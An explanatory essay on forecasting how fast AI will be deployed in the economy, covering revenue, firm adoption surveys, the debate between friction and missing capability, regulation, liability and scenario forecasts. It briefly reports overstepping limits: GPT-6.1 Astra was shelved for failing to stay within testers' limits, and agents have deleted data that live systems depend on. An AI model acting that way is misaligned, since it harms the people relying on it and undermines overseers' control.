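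Revenue is an imperfect measure of work too. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026, so its customers got more work for each dollar. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so most people's chats add nothing to subscription revenue. Some revenue doesn't come from deployment. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* suggests that these customers include other developers training models on Claude's answers.

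Revenue growth can also change quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose more than 140% between the first and second quarters of 2026 but only about 47% between the second and third, so its doubling time lengthened from a little over two months to more than five. OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Li and Bye's extrapolation implies that the leading developers will be earning a combined $200 billion a year at the end of 2026. This looks too high, because Anthropic and the others would have to earn the remaining $150 billion, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to only $68 billion a year.

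The two companies' combined third-quarter revenue was $108 billion at an annual rate, still only about 0.1% of world output.

### What a curve fitted to the Census data can't tell

The Census series is too short to show where adoption will level off. The table below illustrates this with three logistic curves that all pass through the figures for mid-November 2025 and early October 2026 but have different ceilings.

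| Assumed ceiling (share of firms) | Share in October 2027 | Share at the end of 2030 | Years from October 2026 to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 30% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 33% | 47% | 3.3 |
| 100% | 35% | 73% | 6.6 |

The curves with ceilings of 50% and 100% are two percentage points apart a year after the last data point, and 26 points apart by the end of 2030. The survey result once moved by 1.4 points from one round to the next, so it could take well over a year to tell which curve fits better.

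The estimated speed isn't reliable either. With rounded figures of 18% for November 2025 and 22% for July 2026, the same calculation gives about nine years to reach 90% of a 100% ceiling and about five years to reach 90% of a 50% ceiling. Adding less than three months of data shortens these estimates to 6.6 and 3.3 years, mostly because adoption sped up over the summer. Using all 24 surveys instead of two barely changes the estimate for a 100% ceiling (6.7 years).

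The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects that without more government support, about 45% of firms and more than 80% of large ones will use AI by the end of the decade, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026). The overall figure is close to the curve with a 50% ceiling. But large firms already seem on course to pass 50%, so a ceiling that low is hard to defend unless most small firms never find a use for AI.

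For forecasts six months ahead, firms' own plans are a better guide than a fitted curve. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption matched this by the end of June. At the end of 2025, about 21% planned to, and 21.7% were using it in late June 2026. Adoption has since slightly exceeded plans. Between December and May, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and by early October 24.6% were.

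### From more AI work to more output

Programming is a good place to trace AI's work through to its results, because programmers leave a record of each stage. He et al. (2026) studied 802 developers whose pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared body of code, doubled. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%.

A simple calculation shows how so much extra coding could produce so few extra releases. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and that nothing else changes. The work per release falls to

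0.36/2.8 + 0.64 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so the same team can make 1/0.77, or about 1.3, times as many releases. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, but it is a believable figure, since people also have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, this team would make only 1.6 times as many releases. Another possibility is that much of the extra code isn't worth releasing. AI that could review and test code would help in the first case, but in the second, it would first have to write more useful code.

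The effects on whole firms are weaker. In the 2026 survey by McKinsey, a consultancy, the share of firms reporting any effect on profits was flat. In the Deloitte survey, 23% of the Canadian businesses using AI reported lower costs, and 22% reported revenue growth tied to AI. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years. They expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, which is less than half a percentage point a year.

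Small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey view AI more favorably, with 93% of those using it reporting a positive impact. This is consistent with the other surveys, because an owner can finish the paperwork earlier without earning more. People may also misjudge how much time AI saves them, as programmers did in METR's trial.

Economists therefore have little to find when they look for AI's effect in national productivity statistics. Executives in the October version of the survey by Yotzov and colleagues put the gain at only about 0.2% a year, according to 24 Chasa. Productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons, so an effect this small would be hard to detect even with perfect statistics. The gain is also about what one would expect from the hours people spend using AI. The estimate for August 2024, for example, was that people used AI for 0.5% to 3.5%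 of working hours, which would raise productivity by about 0.1% to 0.9% if AI made those hours 25% more productive.

### Friction or missing capability?

AI may have had little effect because organisations are slow to change, or because it still can't do most jobs reliably. If unreliability is the obstacle, deployment could jump once models improve. But slow organisational change could delay deployment for years, even if models become much better.

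Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in essays in 2025 that big companies were holding back mainly because the models lacked capabilities, not because managers were resistant to change. He said companies were finding it hard to get normal, humanlike work out of the models. In his view, employees become valuable by learning from their mistakes and picking up how the firm works, and language models did not learn on the job like this. If they did, Patel argued, firms would find it easier to take on an AI than a person, because the AI could read all of the firm's messages and files within minutes and the firm could copy one that had proved itself, whereas every new human employee is a risk. He also pointed out that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, far more than AI companies take in.

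The comparison with wages is the weaker part of this case. Redwood Research estimates that running a model costs about 3% of what a person would. At that rate, $108 billion a year could buy work that would cost $3.6 trillion if people did it. The true value is probably much lower, because a lot of the money pays for casual chats and failed attempts, but revenue is low partly because AI is cheap. The argument about hiring is stronger, because firms constantly take on new people without redesigning their work. But even if an AI could learn like a new employee, firms might have to wait for laws and contracts like the ones that already cover people.

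Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the other view. As Second Thoughts summarises it, safety concerns, regulation and inertia slow adoption, and much of what an organisation knows is not written down. But some of their evidence supports Patel. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital is right to refuse a tool that doesn't work well enough, so its refusal doesn't show that it is slow to change.

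Some obstacles to adoption could be either friction or missing capability. Appel and colleagues found that complex uses of Claude depend on giving the model the right background information, which some firms would have to gather from old databases and their staff. This looks like friction if gathering the information is the firm's job, but like missing capability if a good employee would have found it without help. A better model removes the obstacle only if it can gather the information itself. Cost seems to matter less, since the tasks that businesses most often gave Claude tended to be more expensive.

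Use inside AI companies helps separate the explanations, because their staff know the models well and have every reason to use them. At Anthropic, where Claude writes about 90% of the code, engineers' average daily output of code in the third quarter of 2026 was 45 times what it was in 2024, according to Mint. The largest increase Demirer and colleagues report, 180%, is only 2.8-fold. The comparison is rough because the dates and models differ and the amount of code is a poor measure of its value. Still, a gap this large suggests that many ordinary firms could get much more out of AI in programming without waiting for better models.

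Other evidence from organizations that face little friction in adopting AI supports Patel. Epoch AI's staff study AI for a living, yet none of the models they tested meets their standard for an employee. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose 4.7-fold in a year, but probably more because of demand for its models than because of the work the models do for its staff.

A better test would compare the share of coding that AI does at Anthropic with the share at an ordinary software firm. If both use the same models, the difference would mostly reflect friction. The test would also compare AI's share of coding within Anthropic with its share of other work there, such as legal work or recruitment. Because friction is low across the whole company, that difference would mostly reflect missing capability. The available figures are mostly about coding, so people outside Anthropic can't yet make the second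 comparison well.

The timing of growth also offers evidence about whether missing capability or friction is slowing adoption. If missing capability is the obstacle, use should jump soon after a better model or feature comes out. This happened on Claude's website, where the share of use that involved searching databases and other sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% within months of Anthropic adding web search. But the share of firms using AI has risen fairly steadily, and firms predicted it well six months ahead, which would have been difficult if adoption depended on surprising new models. Friction may therefore control how fast new firms start using AI, while new capabilities control how much existing users do with it. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more, which also points to friction because such firms have fewer old procedures to change. However, younger firms may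 also do different kinds of work.

Many firms that already use AI see no benefit, and friction in getting started can't explain that. A partner at Deloitte Canada says one reason is that someone saves 10 minutes with AI and a colleague then spends 20 minutes cleaning up the result. Training might help, and 77% of the businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey would like more of it. But if even experts have to clean up the output, the more likely cause is that the models aren't capable enough, and firms would be sensible to wait for a more reliable one before giving AI more of that work.

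## Which human decisions could slow or speed deployment?

A more reliable model removes one of a firm's reasons to wait, but the firm may still need a regulator's approval, an insurer willing to cover the AI's mistakes, and staff who will work with it. Decisions like these mostly change uptake (a) in the deployment formula, although some change the volume of worthwhile work (V) or the physical ceiling (S).

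Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes the fullest case that human decisions will keep deployment slow. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, no matter how fast AI methods improve.

### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention (a new method, such as the large language model), innovation (a product that uses it), and adoption and diffusion, in which use spreads and firms, laws and habits change to suit it. Developers learn what to fix when people use their products, so slow adoption also delays better products. The chess program AlphaZero became superhuman within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of road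 trials could expand on the last.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. They attribute this largely to safety, because complex models are hard to test. Their example is a sepsis tool that failed in hospitals. Its developers had trained it on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which isn't known when an early warning would help.

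The 50 cases are weaker evidence than they seem that safety concerns slow deployment. If a simple formula predicts reoffending about as well as a large neural network, an agency has little reason to switch, even if it has no safety concerns.

Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, thinks the whole argument depends on one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will keep supervising AI and paying for safety measures even though stopping could save time and money. Newman expects capable AI to make that choice harder.

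In September 2025, in a newsletter also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor called the framework "as much a prescription as a prediction". A forecaster has to separate the two, because someone can agree that hospitals should keep doctors in charge and still doubt that every hospital will.

The same newsletter post argues that "deployment is not diffusion", where deployment means making a capability available in a product, whether or not people use it much. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but apparently only 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. But this second example partly counts against the post's argument, because use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to select them automatically. A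 developer's design decision achieved in a day what had seemed to require a slow change in users' habits.

Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He says the last step, in which organisations restructure themselves around AI, takes decades and has not really begun even in software. Coding was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work to begin with, close to the 36% share that would explain why so much extra code has led to so few extra releases. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what gets released.

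Narayanan also reports tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters to employers because an agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks can take over those tasks, whereas one that fails at random 30% of the time needs someone to check everything. For now, he says, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without supervision.

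### What those who expect fast change reply

Scott Alexander wrote a reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, for the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*. The group expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and thinks claims about what AI can't do will be irrelevant once the resulting models exist. Narayanan concedes that his framework holds only if there is no discontinuity. His main candidate for a discontinuity is self-improving AI.

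In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). According to the statement, the *AI 2027* side expects continuous progress that accelerates rapidly around the time AI automates AI research, while the *AI as Normal Technology* side expects gradual growth like that brought by earlier technologies.

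They still disagree about what self-improvement would change outside the laboratory. Narayanan's best example is medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, and a better AI design would not shorten them. Newman suggests two answers that people who expect fast deployment might give. The first is the familiar argument that AI could fit itself into existing jobs. The second is that AI might be so useful that start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, adopt it first and take business from everyone else.

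Some of the wait in a clinical trial is fixed, because no human decision can make a patient's disease progress faster. But much of it depends on how fast people recruit patients, review results and make decisions. In 2020, regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists identified the virus. Governments had paid for speed and let companies overlap steps they normally take one after another. A 10-year average is therefore good evidence of how long approval takes under ordinary rules, but not of the shortest time possible.

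### Permission, liability and labour law

Medicine also shows how the law can limit how much of the work AI does, even when many people use it. According to an American Medical Association survey cited in AI as Normal Technology, a majority of doctors use AI, but this includes transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. A doctor who let AI make the diagnosis would have to consider malpractice suits, professional codes and the rules on medical devices.

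Adoption in a regulated profession like medicine may come in jumps rather than along a smooth S-curve. As long as the law requires a doctor to make a decision, AI can do only the work around it. If a legislature allows AI to renew prescriptions or read scans alone, a large amount of work becomes available to AI at once, and hospitals that already use AI for notes could quickly extend it to these tasks. Narayanan says regulation often prohibits productive uses of today's systems, in many cases for good reasons, and will have to change before adoption can go much further.

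Liability can slow deployment by making AI more expensive to use. Suppose that AI does a $60 task for $1.80 but makes a mistake in one task out of 1,000, and that each mistake costs $50,000 in damages. The expected damages are $50 a task, which uses up most of the saving. But if a human professional makes the same mistake equally often and the employer pays for it either way, the damages add $50 to both costs and AI is still much cheaper. Liability therefore slows deployment when AI's mistakes are more frequent or more expensive than a person's, or when the damages fall on someone who did not have to pay before. For example, a hospital might hesitate to take on a risk that its doctors' own insurance used to cover.

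Insurers can add to the delay because they have few past claims to base prices on. An insurer that feared AI would make one mistake in every 200 tasks would have to charge at least $250 a task. The hospital would then keep its doctors, who cost $110 a task including damages, even if AI was just as safe as they are. This delay should shrink as claims data build up, but the data come only from places that already let AI do the work. Narayanan says that many companies that rushed to automate are now recognising the limits, costs and even legal liabilities, for example when an agent deletes data that a live system depends on.

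Labour law can require a human decision even when nobody's safety is at stake, as California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone does. The ban's direct effect on deployment is small, because deciding whom to dismiss is a tiny part of an economy's work. A law requiring a person to review everything AI did would matter far more. If each review took a tenth of the time the task used to take, an employer would still need one worker for every ten it had before, however capable AI became.

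How much a rule requiring human review slows deployment depends on whether reviewers do the job properly. A manager who approves each recommendation in ten seconds technically complies with many of these rules, and the firm saves almost as much as it would without them. Unions and courts can insist on a real review, so forecasters can learn more from how a law is enforced than from its text.

### Data centres and withheld models

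Local opposition can lower the physical limit on deployment by delaying data centres, as with Texas's pause on grid approvals. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and every new site opens six months late, the total at any given date will be 37% smaller than it would have been. If only a tenth of sites are delayed, the reduction is less than 4%. It is even smaller while memory chips are scarcer than sites with power, because developers can install the same chips elsewhere.

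Local limits would start to constrain deployment if many regions imposed them together. That could happen, since residents in different places have similar complaints about land and electricity bills and can copy one another's campaigns. Sarma and colleagues list public resistance, labour opposition and movements for a pause in AI development among the forces that could slow deployment regardless of AI's capabilities.

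Developers can also delay or restrict their own models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from September 2026, starting with a limited set of organisations, and the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Such refusals block one kind of work but barely affect an accountant's or a programmer's use of the model.

A developer's decision to shelve a model affects every use of it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits its testers set. By November, however, Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. The decision seems to have delayed deployment by months at most, and customers could use rival models in the meantime. Most firms are also far from making full use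 of the models they already have, so a short pause in frontier releases should have little effect on how much work AI does across the economy.

Deployment could still be fast even under a long pause that covered every developer. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. The plan relies on a verified agreement between the United States and China. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year". The group wants to hold back the most dangerous capabilities while the world uses the rest.

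### What pushes the other way

Competition discourages any company or country from slowing AI down alone. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, writes that slowing AI down would probably be good if there were an elegant way to do it, but that development continues very quickly without a coordinated global slowdown. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies under this competitive pressure. He also reports that about 1,337 employees have asked the United States to help them pace AI progress. They want outside help because a company that slows down by itself mostly just loses customers to its rivals.

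Firms that use AI face the same pressure. If one insurer uses AI to settle claims in an hour, its competitors can't keep taking a week. Competition can also spread AI where it produces little of value. Narayanan points out that AI has made lawsuits easier to file, which means more work for lawyers on both sides. A law firm may have to adopt AI just to keep up with its opponents, and AI would then do a great deal of legal work without making anyone much better off. Forecasters can therefore underestimate adoption if they assume that firms will wait for clear productivity gains.

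Competition between governments could also speed deployment. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that in past technological revolutions, spreading a new technology through the economy mattered more to a country's success than inventing it first. A government that believes this has a reason to remove obstacles to adoption, whatever it thinks about the race to build the most capable model.

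Some governments are already loosening their rules. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor named the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, as one of the laws that limit how fast AI is deployed. In July 2026 the EU postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A forecast that treated the original dates as fixed would have been wrong within 15 months. The postponement may speed deployment less than it appears to, because a hospital that expects strict rules in 2028 has reason to be careful about what it installs in 2027.

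Governments can speed up deployment as customers. A large guaranteed order lets manufacturers build capacity before private demand is certain, as wartime orders did for aircraft and tanks. When public agencies use AI for claims, records or inspections, they also give insurers and cautious private buyers a track record to judge it by. But agencies are often slow customers. American air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although the problems this causes are plain. Government purchasing will probably speed up deployment most where a government wants something new, such as a weapon, and least where AI would have to replace a system that thousands of officials already use.

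Governments can change the pace of deployment fastest through emergency powers, which let them suspend licensing rules, take over land for power lines or order factories to make robots. In a war or pandemic, they could lift several limits at once, including physical ones that depend on permits. An emergency caused by AI itself would more likely lead to restrictions, though these can be narrow. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators kept trading algorithms legal and introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply.

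### Putting numbers on social delay

Forecasters can include such decisions by estimating uptake sector by sector. For each sector, they estimate its share of the work for which AI is worthwhile, the chance that law and liability will allow AI to do that work by a given date, and the uptake if AI is allowed. They multiply these three numbers for each sector, then add the results to get expected uptake. The figures below are invented.

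| Sector | Share of worthwhile AI work | Chance that AI is allowed by 2030 | Uptake by 2030 if allowed | Contribution to expected uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office work | 60% | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| Law and finance | 25% | 60% | 40% | 6% |
| Medicine | 15% | 30% | 20% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | | 37% |

If every sector were certain to allow AI, expected uptake would be 43%, only six percentage points higher, because firms would still be learning to use it. If firms had instead had enough time to complete uptake wherever AI was allowed, with the same chances of permission, expected uptake would be about 80% instead of 100%. In this example, legal barriers affect the eventual level of deployment more than its first few years.

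Forecasting when the law will open medicine to AI requires a probability distribution for the delay. The simplest distribution assumes that the law has the same chance of changing every year. If that chance is 8.5%, the probability that medicine will have opened is 30% after four years and 59% after ten, and the median wait is about eight years. A forecaster might base the 8.5% on how often legislatures have let nurses or pharmacists do work once reserved for doctors, or on how long regulators took to review earlier medical devices.

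Such records are easy to misread because they often leave out unfinished cases. Suppose regulators approved five of ten applications after an average of two years, and the other five are still waiting after five years. A list of approved products would give an average wait of two years, but the average across all ten will be at least three and a half years, with no upper limit if some are never approved.

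Where no record exists, forecasters can ask people for probabilities. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten started with a claimed 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge work by 2027. Combining this with a second claim about the gap before AI replaces workers, the commenter got a 1 in 16 chance that AI will replace half of knowledge workers by 2030. This implies a 25% chance of replacement by 2030 if such AI arrives by 2027. But 1 in 16 is only a lower bound, because such AI could also arrive in 2028 and spread in two years. To get the full probability, a forecaster has to add up the probabilities of every combination of arrival date and delay that ends by 2030.

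All these estimates are less reliable than estimates of physical limits, partly because a legislature can change a law much faster than a company can build a chip factory. Also, nobody counts the AI projects that firms never start because a lawyer advised against them, so forecasters can't easily tell how much work a rule is holding back.

Decisions in different sectors also depend on one another. In the table, the chance that medicine and the law and finance sector both open by 2030 is 18% if the two decisions are independent, but could be as high as 30% if the same election or accident determines both. Expected uptake is 37% either way, but very high and very low outcomes are more likely when the decisions are linked. Multiplying sector probabilities as if they were independent therefore makes a forecast look more precise than it is.

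Even people who foresee the technology well can misjudge how society will respond. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast called "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". He has since acknowledged that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

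## How do conditional scenarios bound the range?

A forecaster who can't say whether AI will outperform people at most work by 2030 can still forecast what would follow if it did. To make this kind of conditional forecast, the forecaster turns the most uncertain part of the problem into a condition, assumes that it holds, and forecasts the rest. Repeating this with other conditions gives a set of scenarios. If the forecaster gives each scenario a probability, they can combine the forecasts into one. Without probabilities, the forecasts only show where different assumptions lead.

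### Combining scenarios

If the scenarios cover every possibility and don't overlap, the expected value of an outcome Y is

E(Y) = Σ p_i × E(Y | i),

where p_i is the probability of scenario i, E(Y | i) is the expected value of Y in that scenario, and Σ means adding up over all the scenarios. The uncertainty about Y, measured by its variance (the square of the standard deviation), has two parts:

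Var(Y) = Σ p_i × Var(Y | i) + Σ p_i × (E(Y | i) − E(Y))².

The first part is the average uncertainty that remains within the scenarios. The second comes from not knowing which scenario will happen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI progress has an 80% chance of being slow and a 20% chance of being fast. Expected deployment is 10 million worker-equivalents if progress is slow, with a standard deviation of 5 million, and 60 million if it is fast, with a standard deviation of 30 million. In millions, the calculation is:

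- Expected deployment: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20
- Variance within scenarios: 0.8 × 5² + 0.2 × 30² = 200
- Variance between scenarios: 0.8 × (10 − 20)² + 0.2 × (60 − 20)² = 400

The total variance is 600, so the standard deviation is about 24 million. Learning which scenario will happen would remove two-thirds of the variance on average, so this forecaster should study AI progress before studying adoption.

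Expected deployment must lie between 10 and 60 million whatever probabilities we assign to the scenarios, so they bound the forecast even for someone who refuses to assign any. Actual deployment could still fall outside this range, and could easily exceed 90 million in the fast scenario. The bound on the forecast fails if the scenarios leave out a real possibility.

### Three levels of capability in 2030

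The Forecasting Research Institute used this method in its survey of economists, AI specialists, successful forecasters and the public. It invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 completed the survey, and it kept the 121 who met its criteria. The survey took about eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but correcting for experience and location barely changed the results.

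Respondents gave forecasts for the United States, both overall and under each of three scenarios for AI in 2030. The table shows part of each scenario's description and the economists' answers. The probabilities are averages and the other figures are medians.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
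| Freelance software jobs | Does half of those that take a person a day | Does almost all of those that take five days | Surpasses every freelance engineer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Working hours in which generative AI assists, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
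| The same, 2050 | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% |

According to the instructions, the scenarios describe capability and not adoption, which regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating AI could delay. A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people. The rapid scenario therefore makes V in the deployment formula (the work for which AI is the better choice) very large, but does not specify supply or uptake.

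The forecasts of working hours are the most informative about deployment. Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks in 2030, economists expect it to assist with less than a quarter of American working hours that year, up from about 3% in 2024. They expect 62% by 2050, while the successful forecasters expect 33%.

The forecast economic effects are modest. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%, and the median AI specialist expects 5.3%. Economists also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in January 2025 to 55% in 2050 in the rapid scenario, and to 59.2% in the slow one, where the fall is mainly due to an ageing population. The difference between the scenarios is about four percentage points, or roughly 10 million people. It isn't purely an effect of AI, because a world with rapid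 AI progress would probably differ in other ways too.

For 2025–2029, weighting the economists' growth forecast for each scenario by that scenario's probability gives 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. For working hours, the weighted average is 12.6%, but the overall forecast is only 10.1%. Medians don't have to average exactly, but a gap this large suggests that some respondents gave the rapid scenario less weight in their overall forecast than the probability they assigned to it.

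A reader who disagrees with the probabilities can replace them and keep the growth forecast for each scenario. If the chance of rapid progress were 40% and the other two scenarios kept their relative odds, expected growth would rise from 2.5% to 2.7%. If rapid progress were certain, it would rise only to 3.3%. By these economists' estimates, learning how capable AI will be would change a growth forecast for this decade very little.

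### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published estimates of how much AI will add to growth. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes its conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Cunningham thinks forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI capabilities will progress, and less about how quickly AI will spread or how well it will substitute for people.

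The Institute tested this by splitting the variance in its own survey. It fitted a probability distribution to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, then pooled the distributions. It had asked economists for full ranges only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, so it used those to infer the range for the slow and moderate scenarios combined.

For growth in 2025–2029, the standard deviation is 1.36 percentage points in the combined slow and moderate scenario and 1.98 in the rapid one. Using the medians in the table as expected values, growth is about one point higher in the rapid scenario. With two scenarios, the variance between them is the product of their probabilities times the squared difference:

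- Variance within scenarios: 0.86 × 1.36² + 0.14 × 1.98² ≈ 2.14
- Variance between scenarios: 0.86 × 0.14 × 1² ≈ 0.12

The variance between scenarios is about 5% of the total variance, which agrees with the Institute's own figure of 5.1%. Keeping the slow and moderate scenarios separate would raise it to 8% or 9%.

The Institute then divided both parts again, into each economist's own uncertainty and the differences between economists.

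| Outcome | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | Disagreement about which scenario will happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |

The economists' disagreement is therefore almost all about what happens once AI has a given level of capability, which contradicts Cunningham. But most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen in a given scenario, rather than from disagreement between economists.

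Despite this result, the economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. This difference hardly affects their growth forecasts because they think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. Two economists with probabilities of 6.7% and 20% would therefore differ by only about 0.13 points.

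If both instead thought that rapid progress would double the economy every year, the same difference in probability would put their expected growth rates about 13 percentage points apart, and their disagreement about AI would matter a great deal. The Institute capped growth at 10% when pooling the forecasts to keep a few extreme answers from dominating, so its method can't detect much of this effect.

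Published forecasts cover a much wider range than the survey. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts the economists Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek. Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, while Korinek's scenarios include growth of up to 18% a year, which would make the economy five times as large in a decade. AI Frontiers first attributes the gap to different assumptions about which work AI can do. Cunningham may therefore be right about published forecasts, while the Institute is right about the economists it surveyed.

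### Korinek and Jones's scenarios

The Institute asked people what would follow from each scenario. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published by the Anthropic Institute, instead uses a model of the American economy to calculate the consequences of three scenarios up to 2030. It assigns them no probabilities and says they are not predictions.

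Five inputs describe AI in each scenario. The first is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects. The second is diffusion, the share of instances of those tasks in which somebody uses AI (an instance is one performance of a task, such as reviewing one contract). The others are the productivity gain in each instance, the share of AI use that replaces the worker instead of helping, and the number of new human tasks created for each task automated.

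| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
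| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work instances in which people use AI, which is 4%, 12% or 30%. The gain in productivity across the economy is then roughly

0.6 × m × d × a,

where m is the share of tasks affected, d is diffusion, a is the gain expressed as a natural logarithm, and 0.6 is labour's share of national income. In the substantial scenario, a is 0.45, so productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by more than this because firms replace workers with machines and computers, which increases the total amount of capital by 14%.

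All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues put diffusion at 10%, lower than the 18% of firms that used AI in late 2025, because those firms use it for only some of their work. They put the share of tasks affected at 14%, based on how people use Claude. This estimate includes only tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude, so it measures adoption as well as capability.

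### How much of the spread comes from diffusion

The product m × d × a is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. The share of tasks affected contributes a factor of 2.5, diffusion a factor of 3, and the gain a factor of 2.7. Because these factors multiply, their logarithms add, so diffusion accounts for ln 3 / ln 20, or about 37%, of the difference on a log scale. The other two account for a little less than a third each.

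In the model's exact equations, as in the approximate formula, tripling diffusion roughly triples the GDP gain from AI. The equations are easiest to solve if displaced workers find new jobs at once. Under that assumption, GDP in the extreme scenario is 43% higher than without AI, instead of 32%. Cutting diffusion from 60% to 20%, with everything else unchanged, reduces the 43% gain to about 12%. In the modest scenario, raising diffusion from 20% to 60% increases the gain from 1.6% to about 5%.

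Even a forecaster who knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would face a wide range of outcomes. But fast diffusion alone doesn't produce an extreme result. If AI stays limited to a fifth of tasks and gives modest gains, using it three times as widely adds only a few per cent to GDP.

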